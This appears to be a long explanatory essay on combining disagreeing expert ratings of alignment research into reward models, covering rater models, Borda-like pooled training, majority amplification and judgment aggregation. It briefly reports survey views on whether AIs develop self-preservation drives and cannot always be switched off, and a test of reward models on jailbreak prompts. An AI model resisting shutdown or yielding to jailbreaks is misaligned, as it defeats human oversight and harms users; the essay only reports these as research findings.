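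Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared experts' views by job. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while academics averaged 2.93 and industry staff 2.71. On the statement that advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves, the averages were 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36, which are small differences compared with the standard deviation of 1.03 among individual answers. Knowing someone's job would therefore help a developer predict the first answer but hardly help with the second. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, so their averages are rough.

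### From one right answer to several

The oldest standard method for comparing raters assumes that they are all trying to find the same right answer. In Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, every item has one true category, which nobody observes, and each rater has their own error rates, such as the chance of approving a bad paper. The algorithm makes initial estimates of the true categories, uses them to estimate each rater's error rates, uses those rates to improve the category estimates, and repeats.

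This can fail badly when schools disagree. Suppose ten experimental raters and six theorists give opposite verdicts. The algorithm will probably take the majority's verdicts as the truth and treat the theorists as error-prone. If it estimates that a theorist is right only 20% of the time, on good and bad papers alike, that theorist's approval will count against a paper, multiplying the odds that it is good by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter.

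Welinder and colleagues' 2010 model for image labelling lets raters have different standards. It describes each item by several hidden features and gives each rater a weight for each feature, a threshold for saying yes, and a level of noise. For alignment papers, one feature might be the quality of the evidence and another the relevance to future systems. A harsh rater would have a high threshold, a careless rater would have a high noise level, and raters from the same school would have similar weights. Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X, uses a related latent-factor model.

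Tian and Zhu (2012) dropped the assumption of a single right answer. For each rater and item, they counted the other raters who gave the same kind of answer, and modelled the size of that group as the rater's reliability multiplied by the item's clarity. A rater can therefore disagree with the majority and still count as reliable if enough others agree with them. However, the only theorist in a pool might look unreliable.

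Anthropologists developed a similar approach, cultural consensus theory, to work out what a community believes without an answer key. The basic version defines a person's competence as how well they know the shared answers. The correlation between two people's answers equals the product of their competences, so people with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 should have a correlation of 0.4. Strong negative correlations don't fit this model and suggest that people are drawing on different sets of answers. Later versions allow several sets of shared answers and estimate which set each person follows, along with their competence.

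### A mixture of Bradley–Terry models

When raters compare pairs of papers, a developer can give each latent school its own Bradley–Terry model. The developer needs to know a school's members to fit its scores, but also needs those scores to identify the members. Expectation–maximisation handles this by starting from a guess, then alternating between estimating which raters belong to each school and refitting each school's scores.

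Call the two schools E and T, and let s be the share of raters in school E. The expectation step calculates the probability that rater i belongs to school E:

wᵢ = s · P_E(i) / ( s · P_E(i) + (1 − s) · P_T(i) )

Here P_E(i) is the probability of all of rater i's choices under school E's scores, and P_T(i) is the same for school T. The maximisation step sets s to the average of the wᵢ. It then refits school E's scores to everyone's choices, counting each rater with weight wᵢ, so that the new scores maximise

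Σᵢ wᵢ · log P_E(i)

School T's scores come from the same calculation with weights 1 − wᵢ.

Suppose six raters each compare the same four pairs, and every pair contains one experiment and one theory paper. To keep the arithmetic short, assume each school gives all experiments one score and all theory papers another, so each school has a single probability of picking the experiment. The starting guesses for this probability are 0.6 for school E and 0.4 for school T, with s at 0.5. The two guesses have to differ, or the algorithm would never separate the schools.

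| Rater | Experiments chosen, out of 4 | Probability of school E, round 1 | Probability of school E, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For rater 1, the expectation step gives 0.6⁴/(0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), or 0.84. The six probabilities add up to 3.05, so the maximisation step sets s to 3.05/6, or 0.51. School E's new probability of picking an experiment is the weighted number of experiments chosen, 8.49, divided by the weighted number of choices, 12.20, or 0.70. The same calculation for school T gives 0.30. In Bradley–Terry terms, experiments now score 0.83 above theory in school E and 0.86 below it in school T. A single model for all six raters would have given experiments and theory equal scores, because the raters chose experiments in 12 of 24 comparisons.

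The method can be overconfident. Rater 4 chose two experiments and two theory papers, yet by the fifth round the algorithm assigns this rater to school E with 98% probability. Raters 5 and 6 never chose an experiment, so school T's probability of choosing one falls towards zero, and rater 4's two experiments become almost impossible for a member of school T. With so few choices, the 98% is unreliable. A penalty on large score gaps would also stop school T's gap from growing without limit. The algorithm can also settle on a poor solution, so it is worth running it from several starting guesses.

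*Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) uses expectation–maximisation to fit mixtures of Plackett–Luce models, which extend the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes newer methods that simultaneously infer groups of raters and train a separate policy for each group. If each rater supplies enough data, a developer could instead train a separate reward model for each researcher.

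### What one comparison per rater cannot reveal

All these methods need several ratings from the same person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single comparison per rater cannot distinguish a pool in which everyone is indifferent from one evenly split between strong, opposite preferences. Adding raters would not help, because each paper would still win half the time in both pools.

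Now suppose that each rater compares an experiment with a theory paper twice, using different papers, and that the developer records which answers came from the same person:

| A rater's two choices | Evenly split pool | Indifferent pool |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment both times | 50% | 25% |
| One of each | 0% | 50% |
| Theory both times | 50% | 25% |

The experiment still wins half the comparisons in both pools, but the pairs of answers now differ.

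*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. One comparison per rater reveals the average preference but not the spread of preferences, whereas two reveal the entire distribution. The proof assumes that a rater's score for an item is a weighted sum of the item's features, and that only the weights differ between raters. The raters must be a random sample of the population, and the developer must be able to find pairs of items that differ in any chosen combination of features. The proof allows for random rater errors of the Bradley–Terry kind. Under slightly stronger assumptions, one comparison per rater is enough if the developer asks whether the rater strongly prefers one item.

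In practice, two comparisons per rater would reveal only a rough outline of how opinion varies. The number of raters needed to estimate the spread grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, but finer details require far more raters. Suppose papers have ten features and the developer wants to know how lopsided opinion is, which requires the distribution's third moment. With two comparisons per rater, Ge and colleagues' bound on the number of raters contains a factor of 11¹¹, or about 285 billion. With three, that factor falls to 100, although the constants are larger. Meeting these bounds guarantees enough raters, but fewer might do. Still, in such a small field, a developer should ask each rater for many comparisons. Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically do not keep raters' identities, which makes the spread impossible to recover later.

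### Separating schools from noise, harshness and expertise

Low agreement between experts does not show that they belong to different schools. Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had experts review ideas for research on prompting language models. They randomly split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked the result against the other half. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The same measure gave 66.0% for papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, and 71.9% for papers on language models submitted to the 2024 ICLR conference. Si and colleagues think agreement was lower for ideas most likely because judging them is more subjective without results to look at.

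Those reviews have too few ratings to identify schools reliably. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed 98 of the ideas, which had 228 ratings in total, and 67 of them had only two ratings each. Reviewers also rated few of the same ideas as one another, so there was little chance to see whether the same people kept agreeing. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected a more suitable dataset, in which at least two members of a 105-person panel judged each of 3,888 comparisons between research ideas. It reports similar agreement, 56.8% on overall quality, and a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.60. These two figures are hard to reconcile, since 56.8% agreement on evenly balanced either-or choices would give an alpha of about 0.14.

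Asking the same people again can put a number on how much of the disagreement lasts. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that if different raters disagree with probability D, and one rater asked twice gives different answers with probability d, then

persistent disagreement = 2 × (D − d)

If different raters disagree on 50% of pairs and individuals contradict themselves on 10%, persistent disagreement is 0.8, where 1 is a perfect and permanent split. If individuals also contradict themselves on 50%, it is 0 and the disagreement is all noise. The formula assumes that only a rater's stable views connect their two answers to the same pair. A rater who remembers their first answer and repeats it would make the disagreement look more permanent than it is.

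Some raters may also think that a theorem and an experiment are equally good or impossible to compare, and forcing them to choose hides this. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeating questions cannot reveal how common these judgments are, but letting raters abstain can.

A school exists only if the same raters agree with one another on paper after paper. High persistent disagreement would not prove that there are schools, because sixteen raters with sixteen different, stable standards would produce it too.

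Harshness is easier to deal with. A harsh rater who gives an experiment 5 and a theorem 2 has the same preference as a lenient one who gives them 9 and 6. Having raters compare papers directly removes the difference in harshness. With numerical scores, a developer can subtract each rater's average, but only if everyone rates a similar mix of papers. A theorist who has rated mostly experiments may have a low average because of their school, and subtracting it would hide the difference between schools the developer is looking for.

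Differences in expertise are harder to separate from differences between schools. In Field's survey, 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of less familiar respondents. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises. Similarly, some raters may give theory low scores because they cannot follow it. Carlsmith's test with planted errors would help check this. If two raters find the errors equally well but still disagree about the value of the work, a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

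Raters may also disagree because they understand the question differently. *LitPivot* (2026) had two experts rate how well research ideas drew on existing literature. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.389 to 0.804 after three rounds of discussion and clearer guidelines, which took about 140 minutes in total. The question was narrow, and discussion can also make people conform, but it would be worth clarifying the criteria before treating a disagreement as a difference between schools.

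### How many raters, papers and schools

Placing a rater in a school takes more comparisons when the schools' preferences are more alike. Suppose there are two schools of equal size and every pair contains an experimental paper and a theory paper. If members of one school pick the experimental paper 70% of the time and members of the other pick it 30% of the time, a developer who stops once they are 95% confident of a rater's school needs about 9 comparisons per rater on average. If the figures are 55% and 45%, the developer needs about 136. At half an hour per paper, each rater would spend about 9 hours reading in the first case and 136 in the second.

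To save time, the developer could give all raters a common set of papers on which the schools are likely to disagree, and divide the remaining papers among them. The developer can then compare any two raters directly on the common set. Without one, the comparison depends on the reward model to identify which papers are alike.

Choosing the number of schools is harder because adding a school never makes the best fit worse. In the example with six raters, the logarithm of the probability of their choices rises from −16.6 with one school to −12.8 with two, a gain of 3.8. The Bayesian information criterion, a common safeguard against overfitting, applies a penalty for each extra number that a model has to estimate. Two schools require a second score gap and a value for s, which adds a penalty of 3.2 for 24 choices. The gain is slightly larger than the penalty, so two schools do slightly better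 on this criterion. Six raters who flipped a coin for every pair would differ from one another at least this much about 2% of the time.

A more practical test is to hide some of each rater's choices and see which number of schools best predicts the hidden choices. The developer should also fit the groups on half of the papers and check whether the same people end up together on the other half. If not, the groups probably reflect chance or a few unusual papers.

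### What a cluster does not prove

Field concluded that AI experts cluster into two viewpoints, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) later described these as two polarised camps of experts. But the survey grouped statements rather than people. Field linked two statements in a network if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

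Such correlations would also appear if there were no camps and experts ranged smoothly from unconcerned to very worried, with most somewhere in the middle. Answers to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks averaged 3.13, with a standard deviation of 1.19. Two equal camps at 2 and 4 would give a standard deviation of 1, but a single group spread around 3 could give a similar figure. To distinguish these cases, Field would have needed to compare a model with two groups against one with a continuous range. The survey is also weak evidence about schools within alignment research, because its response rate was about 10% and few respondents worked on safety.

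A mixture model assigns raters to groups even if their opinions vary smoothly. A developer could compare its predictions with those of a model that places each rater on a continuous scale. If the continuous model predicts just as well, the ratings do not support dividing the raters into schools.

The groups also depend on which papers people rate. A theorist and an experimentalist who disagree about the value of experiments might still rank the papers in the same order if all of them are empirical proposals like Ye and Benton's. If the developer used only interpretability papers, the main division might be over sparse autoencoders. Even if a group reappears on every set of papers, its members might agree because they had similar training rather than because they share assumptions about AI risk. Their written critiques would help distinguish these explanations, since people with the same assumptions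 should give similar reasons for their scores.

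## What a single pooled reward does with disagreement

A developer who has not found clear schools, or has not looked for them, can train one reward model on all the comparisons together. This training works like an election under a particular voting rule, which has well-known flaws, so the pooled reward is less neutral than it sounds, even though every comparison counts equally.

### Pooled training as an election

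Suppose ten raters compare three papers: an experiment E, a theorem T, and a compromise C that proves a modest result and tests it on a current model. Six of the raters are experimentalists who prefer E to C and C to T. The other four are theorists who rank the papers in the reverse order.

A paper's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. Six in ten raters prefer E to C, and six in ten prefer E to T, so E scores 0.6. C gets 0.4 against E and 0.6 against T, so it scores 0.5. T gets 0.4 against each, so it scores 0.4.

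*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks items in the order of their Borda scores. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each item any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

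The proof is short. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Training looks for the scores R that minimise

−Σ P(y ≻ z) · log σ( R(y) − R(z) )

where the sum covers every ordered pair of papers. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

average over z of σ( R(y) − R(z) ) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

The right side is the Borda score of y, and the left side is the share of comparisons that the reward model predicts y will win. If a paper's comparison with itself counts as a tie, the left side is the same function of R(y) for every paper. That function increases with R(y), so a paper with a higher Borda score has a higher reward.

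In the example, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.27 for E, 0 for C and −0.27 for T. The reward model predicts that E will beat C 57% of the time and T 63% of the time. The true figure is 60% for both pairs, so each prediction is off by about three percentage points, although their average is correct.

Raters can exploit this rule by misreporting their preferences. The four theorists cannot make T win, but if they claimed to prefer C to T, C would score 0.7 and beat E, giving them their second choice instead of their last. The experimental raters could respond by claiming to like C least, and E would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled training gives raters this incentive. The incentive probably matters more for alignment researchers than for people who rate chatbots, because researchers know that their ratings could influence the direction of their field.

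If the theorists honestly liked C best, C would also win with 0.7, even though six of the ten raters put E first. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda scoring as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrow majority. Critics object that it helps bland candidates, which in research could mean papers that nobody minds and few find important.

### Near-copies

Now suppose that the policy also writes two near-copies of T, and every rater ranks both just below the original. Nobody has changed their mind about E, C or T, yet the winner changes:

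| Paper | Borda score among three papers | Borda score among five papers |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| T | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| First near-copy of T | – | 0.45 |
| Second near-copy of T | – | 0.20 |

T still gets only 0.4 against E and against C, but it now beats each of its two copies unanimously, so its average rises to (0.4 + 0.4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.7. Two near-copies of E would have raised E to 0.8 in the same way. This works only if the copies are worse than the original. If raters could not tell them apart from T and split evenly, T would reach only 0.45 and E would stay ahead.

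Near-copies are likely because language models tend to write many versions of the same few ideas. A developer could also create them by accident, for example by sampling more drafts for requests about theory.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to papers in crowded areas. If each of the three theory papers counted as a third of a paper, T would fall to 0.55 and E would win again. The remedy comes with a proof that near-copies cannot change the rewards much, but the proof assumes that raters split almost evenly between nearly identical papers. That assumption fails in the example, where everyone prefers T to its copies. Someone also has to decide which papers count as close, and an experimentalist may see three theorems about agency as variations on one idea while a theorist sees three separate contributions.

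Developers can also reduce each pair to a majority verdict before training, which Halpern and colleagues say many prominent AI developers do. The reward model then ranks papers by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. E wins four contests, C three and T two, so the near-copies no longer help T. However, the reward model can no longer distinguish a 51% majority from a unanimous vote.

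### How training magnifies a small majority

Even a reward that records the size of the majority correctly can produce a policy that nearly ignores the minority. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of weight β has a known best solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( R(x, y) / β )

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the policy can write only E or T and is equally likely to write either at first. If 60% of raters prefer E, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With β at 0.1, E becomes exp(4.05), or about 58, times as likely as T, so the policy writes E about 98% of the time.

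| Raters who prefer E | Reward gap | Share of E if β = 1 | Share of E if β = 0.1 | Share of E if β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Even if the starting policy had written theorems nine times out of ten, the 60% majority for experiments would still raise the share of experiments to about 86% with β at 0.1.

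*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the extreme case of this effect, in which a 51% majority and no penalty lead to a policy that only ever writes what the majority prefers. The paper proposes a different penalty, which makes the policy's output match the raters' split. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard methods can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. It also explains that the usual penalty is hard to tune because β controls two terms at once, one that favours variety and one that favours answers the original model would have written. The paper instead gives each term a separate weight. In the example, a weight of 1 on variety would make the policy write E 60% of the time, whatever the other weight was.

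Matching the raters' split lets more bad work through, because the sharpening that removes minority views also removes bad work. Suppose 90% of raters in both schools prefer E to a paper reporting a careless experiment, and the policy was equally likely to write either at first. With β at 0.1, the policy would practically never write the careless paper, but with β at 1 it would write one for every nine copies of E. Because the pooled reward gives each paper a single number, a developer cannot make the training strict about carelessness and tolerant of differences between schools.

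### What comparisons leave out

The pooled reward can also rank the wrong option higher because comparisons do not record how strongly raters prefer one option to the other. In the earlier example, experimental raters gave E 8 and T 5, while theorists gave E 4 and T 9. E averages 6.4 in this pool and T averages 6.6, but E gets the higher reward because it wins 60% of the comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a chatbot for college applicants. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A few users need the grant badly, but training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention it less.

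Economists call this loss "distortion". They assume that each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every paper, then divide the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that training produces. Distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all sets of utilities that fit the comparisons. A distortion of 2 means the raters might be getting only half the average utility that the best policy would give them.

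If raters never made mistakes, distortion could be unlimited, because a rater who barely prefers E would choose it as reliably as one who strongly prefers it. Mistakes reveal a little about the strength of a preference, because raters make more of them when their preference is weak. Suppose 60% of raters are experimentalists who value E at 0.4 and T at 0, and 40% are theorists who value T at 1 and E at 0. Suppose also that a rater with the largest possible preference still picks the paper they value less 1% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the experimentalists then choose E 86% of the time and the theorists choose it 1% of the time. E wins 52% of all comparisons, although its average utility is 0.24 and T's is 0.40. If the experimentalists valued E at only 0.3, they would choose it less consistently, and T would win.

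*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calculates the worst cases. With the same 1% error rate, the best method it studies, Nash learning from human feedback, has a distortion of at most about 2.34, so the raters get at least 43% of the average utility they could have had. Nash learning skips the reward score and trains a policy to do well in head-to-head comparisons against any other policy. If training has no drift penalty and raters rarely make mistakes, the worst case for a pooled reward is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning.

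These are worst cases, and the loss in the example with scores of 8, 5, 4 and 9 is only 3%. Calculating distortion also requires assuming that raters' utilities are comparable. If they aren't, counting everyone's preference equally would be fairer.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If every rater prefers paper A to paper B, any reasonable method should rank A above B. Borda scoring does, because A also beats every other paper at least as often as B does. But the proof about Borda scores assumes that each paper's score can be set independently. A real reward model has to score papers that nobody has rated, so it calculates scores from features of the text, which makes the scores of different papers depend on one another.

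Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that unanimity can then fail for linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. To see how this can happen in the running example, suppose the reward model sees two features, experimental content and clarity. Experimental raters value both equally, while theorists, to simplify, only want less experimental content. The developer trains the reward model on E, C and T, then uses it to score T2, a revised version of the theorem.

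| Paper | Experimental content | Clarity | Value to an experimental rater | Value to a theorist | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0.81 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.54 |
| T | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| T2 | 0.9 | 1.15 | 2.05 | −0.9 | 0.24 |

All ten raters prefer T2 to T, but T2 gets the lower reward. The best-fitting rewards for E, C and T are spaced 0.27 apart, and experimental content also rises in equal steps. Experimental content alone therefore explains the comparisons completely, so clarity gets a weight of zero.

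Adding comparisons with T2 to the training data would correct this case. But Ge and colleagues prove that, under Bradley–Terry training and many similar methods, the reversal remains for some sets of papers even when every comparison is included. In these sets, the papers in the unanimous pair are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss, and the disputed pairs determine the weights. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports a mistaken value in Ge and colleagues' proof but says that correcting it leaves the result intact.

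More flexible reward models do not remove the problem entirely. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their counterexamples need more papers as the reward model becomes more flexible, from 8 for a polynomial of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They also placed the papers very carefully, so the proofs do not show how often a real reward model would fail in this way.

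Hollender and Kraiczy's explanation still suggests that disagreement between rival schools could make a pooled reward model worse at recognising what they agree on. Disagreement between raters limits how far apart the model can score any two papers, and the model uses this limited range mostly for comparisons that are common or involve very different papers. In a pool of alignment researchers, those would often be comparisons of experiments with theory. Smaller differences that both schools care about, such as whether a paper states its assumptions, could then get too little weight.

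### Attempts to enforce the axioms

Ge and colleagues tested methods against two axioms (conditions that a fair method should meet), unanimity and majority consistency. Majority consistency requires the rewards to follow the majority's choices on all pairs whenever those choices fit into a single ranking. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, preferring papers that beat more of the others by majority vote, and accepts only rankings that a linear reward can produce without reversing a unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the rule returns nothing if no linear reward respects every unanimous preference.

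Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard training and change the data. They prove that a linear reward always respects unanimity if the differences between compared papers all have the same length and are spread evenly over every possible direction. Rescaling can equalise the lengths, but spreading the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. In the running example, the developer would need pairs of papers that differ in clarity but have the same experimental content.

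Majority consistency can fail even with such data, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable. If 51% of raters belong to one school and 49% to the other, the axiom requires the reward to follow the larger school on every disputed pair. If two raters in a hundred moved from the larger school to the smaller, the reward would have to flip on all of those pairs. A developer may prefer a reward that changes gradually.

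Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given, add a separate correction to each paper's linear score, and find the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. A new paper has no correction, so only the linear part is useful for training a policy. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong.

They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. For each question, five people had ranked four statements. On samples of 500 questions, the linear part of the second version reversed 0.4% of unanimous preferences and 1.7% of other majority preferences. A linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2% and 22.7%, respectively. These figures come from the comparisons the method was fitted to, so they do not show how well it would rank new statements.

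Both schools would benefit from the improvement on unanimous preferences, but the much larger improvement on majority preferences would mainly benefit whichever school has more raters. In the example with near-copies, enforcing the majority's ranking would correct an arbitrary result by putting E back in first place, but the theorists would still lose every disputed pair.

### When pooling is right

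Pooling works well when disagreement is noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward ranks items by their average utility if each rater's deviation from the average is random and follows the same distribution for every item. Comparisons between two experimental papers about the same method may come close to meeting this condition, because most raters would look for the same strengths and flaws, and their differences would mostly cancel out.

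The condition fails for a comparison between E and T because a rater's school predicts the direction of the deviation. It can also fail when raters don't belong to schools, if ratings of theory are noisier than ratings of experiments.

A pooled reward also uses all the data, which matters when expert time is scarce. Suppose ten raters provide 600 comparisons, 240 of them from the four theorists. On questions where the schools agree, a reward model trained only on the theorists' comparisons would have random errors about 1.6 times as large as those of a model trained on all 600.

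Siththaranjan and colleagues studied what pooling does when two standards conflict only some of the time. They used an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons were about which chatbot answer was more helpful and half were about which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on ordinary questions and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

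| Training data | Agreement with raters about helpfulness | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 73% | 52% |
| Harmlessness only | 50% | 4% |
| Both, pooled | 68% | 25% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on ordinary questions, where being helpful rarely does harm. On jailbreaks, where the two standards conflict directly, its results were between those of the other models, and it still scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. A reward pooled from rival schools of alignment research might similarly be fairly accurate on whether an experiment is sound but give an unreliable compromise on whether the field needs more experiments or more theory.

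## Treating ratings as judgments of fact instead of preferences

The pooled reward treats each comparison as a vote. That suits a rater who means "I want more work like this", but a rater may instead mean "this work is sound and will make AI safer", which is a claim that can be wrong. A developer should treat raters fairly if they are expressing preferences, but if they are making claims, the developer should use the method most likely to reach the right answer, even if it gives some raters less influence.

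### What a rating can mean

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for people who rate AI output. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority, like a small legislature. Designers who want to extend their own judgment can reject raters who disagree with them. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings, when it counted agreement below 75% against an applicant. Designers who want evidence about a fact should choose raters for their expertise. Designers who give raters authority should pick a representative sample of the public and expect them to disagree.

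Alignment experts are a poor fit for the authority role because they are not a representative sample of the people AI will affect. A school therefore has no obvious right to a share of the research agenda. The better reason to treat schools evenly is that nobody knows which is right.

A rating of alignment research usually combines judgments on several questions. One is often about the threat model, the account of how an AI system could cause serious harm.

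| Question | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| Does the proof hold, or does the experiment support its conclusion? | A fact that experts can often check now |
| Is the threat model realistic? | A fact that may stay uncertain for years |
| Would the method work on a far more capable model? | A fact that nobody can check yet |
| Does preventing extreme suffering matter more than preventing extinction? | A value |
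| Should the field do more of this work? | A mixture of facts and values |

Coyne recommends asking such questions separately and choosing the raters, instructions and aggregation method to suit each one. Asking them separately would also prevent some disagreements that arise only because raters understand a vague question differently.

Some raters may have no settled answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer questions without holding an opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. An interpretability researcher may never have thought much about a particular threat model, and the rating form should let them say so.

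### Majorities that contradict themselves

Asking separate questions creates a new problem. Suppose a paper deserves follow-up only if its threat model is realistic and its result is sound, and that eleven raters from three schools answer as follows:

| School | Raters | Realistic threat model? | Sound result? | Deserves follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 4 | Yes | No | No |
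| C | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | | Yes, 7 to 4 | Yes, 7 to 4 | No, 8 to 3 |

School B might consist of theorists who fear the scenario but find a gap in the argument, and school C of experimentalists who find no gap in the argument but think the scenario far-fetched. If school A accepts both premises, each premise has majority support, yet most raters reject the conclusion that follows from them, even though every rater is consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that a valid contract existed, and most may find that the defendant breached it, while only a minority find both and hold the defendant liable.

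List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. Their theorem concerns rules that turn the yes-or-no judgments of two or more people into a single set of judgments. It sets three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts any combination of individual judgments, provided that each person's own judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: swapping the judgments of any two people makes no difference to the result.
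- Systematicity: the result for each statement depends only on people's judgments of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No rule that meets all three conditions can guarantee a rational set of collective judgments. A set is rational here if it includes each statement or its negation, contains no contradictions, and includes everything that follows from its members.

A case with one rater from each school shows why. Two raters accept that the threat model is realistic, two accept that the result is sound, and two accept that the paper fails at least one of these tests. Each statement has two supporters, so under anonymity and systematicity the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because rejecting the third statement means accepting that the paper passes both tests, and therefore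 that the threat model is realistic.

A developer therefore has to give something up. Letting one person decide would avoid contradictions, but it would let that person's school set the agenda. The developer could instead require a supermajority. List and Pettit report that, with three questions, accepting only answers backed by more than two-thirds of the raters (at least eight of the eleven in the example) prevents contradictions. The raters would then reject follow-up without deciding which premise was false, so the policy would not learn what to improve.

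*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that majority voting also avoids the dilemma if the raters can line up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. The three schools above cannot line up this way because each is alone on one question (C on the threat model, B on the result and A on follow-up). Whichever school is in the middle will have the other two on opposite sides of it, even though they agree with each other on the question where it is alone.

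The theorem does not cover degrees of confidence. A developer could average the raters' probabilities, and the averages would be consistent with one another, but the developer would still have to choose between two estimates of the probability that the paper deserves follow-up. If all eleven raters are certain of their answers, averaging their probabilities for that conclusion gives 3/11, or 27%. Multiplying the averages for the two premises, as if they were independent, gives (7/11)², or 40%.

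### Voting on premises or on conclusions

The remaining option is to have the raters vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democracy and Argument*, a short version of their *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), compares how often this method and a direct vote on the conclusion give the right answer.

They started from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of raters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

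M = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n, and the sum runs over every k greater than n/2. If p is above one half, M rises towards 1 as the group grows. Eleven raters who are each right 60% of the time give a majority that is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 raters the figure is about 98%.

Bovens and Rabinowicz applied this to decisions with two premises, such as whether a professor deserves tenure for both teaching and research. With eleven raters who are right about each premise 60% of the time, their formulas give:

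| Outcome | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a paper when both premises are true | 57% | 17% |
| Reject a paper when one premise is false | 81% | 97% |
| Reject a paper when both premises are false | 94% | over 99% |

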